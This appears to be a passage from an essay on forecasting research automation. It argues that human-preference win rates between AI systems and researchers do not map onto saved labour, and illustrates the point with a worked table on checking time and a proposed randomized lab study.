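- A fixed set of tasks, human submissions and frozen AI systems would have to stay in use for years. Judges could then compare some of the old submissions again each year, which would reveal any change in their standards. The tasks would have to remain private, or developers could train on them.
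- Someone would have to establish how a given win rate relates to the amount of human labour that research still takes.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,201 votes from people comparing 12 agents that operate a computer. The resulting ranking differed strikingly from those of fixed tests, and correctness was the main influence on the votes. This is some encouraging evidence that people can reward correct work when they can see whether the computer did what they asked. Research results are harder to judge. Reviewers took days to find out what was wrong with the two rejected papers by AI agents.

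### Why a 70% win rate does not replace a researcher

Better ratings can't satisfy one requirement for an anchor, the link to labour. Suppose that an AI system and a researcher each do the same 100 research tasks, and that qualified judges prefer the AI's work in 70 of them. This result wouldn't show that the researcher is no longer needed, or is needed for only 30% of the work.

Neither conclusion follows, because a preference doesn't show whether the losing work was good enough to use. Say that each task takes the researcher eight hours. If the AI's work is unusable in the 30 tasks it loses, somebody has to check all 100 results to find those 30, and then the researcher has to do them again. The total depends on how long a check takes:

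| The AI's work in the 30 lost comparisons | Time to check one result | Human hours for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Usable, though less good, so nobody checks | None | 0 |
| Unusable | 2 hours | 440 |
| Unusable | 6 hours | 840 |

Without the AI, the tasks would take 800 hours. The same 70% win rate can therefore mean saving all of the labour, saving 45% of it, or adding 5% to it. In general, the AI saves time only if checking a result takes a smaller fraction of the time needed to do the task without the AI than the fraction of results that are usable. Checking research can be slow, since finding a subtle error may take nearly as long as running the experiment.

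Forecasting that AI will replace researchers once its win rate passes 50% can also give a date that is too late. An AI system that wins only 30% of comparisons could replace the researcher in all 100 tasks if its work is always good enough and costs far less. OpenAI estimated that AI models did GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, according to systems-analysis.ru, though the estimate leaves out the time humans spend supervising and correcting them. A company might well accept slightly worse results at that price.

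The comparison also starts after somebody has chosen the 100 tasks. If the researcher spends a fifth of their time deciding what to work on, an AI could win every comparison without doing any of that work. Agent Arena's users give some idea of how much direction people want to keep. Most hand over a whole job in their first message, but Arena found that after seeing the first response, they take back control far more often than they give up more of it.

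To connect a win rate with labour, someone would have to measure both. A laboratory could assign projects at random to teams with and without an AI system, then count the human hours behind each result that other researchers reproduced. Suppose it did this with several generations of AI and found that hours per result fell by 20% at a win rate of 60%, by half at 75% and by 95% at 90%. A forecaster who defined research automation as a 95% fall in human hours could then use a 90% win rate as the threshold.

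The relation might not last, because researchers will move to work outside the fixed set as AI systems take over the tasks in it. An AI system could then win 90% of comparisons on the old tasks while people still spent their days on new ones.
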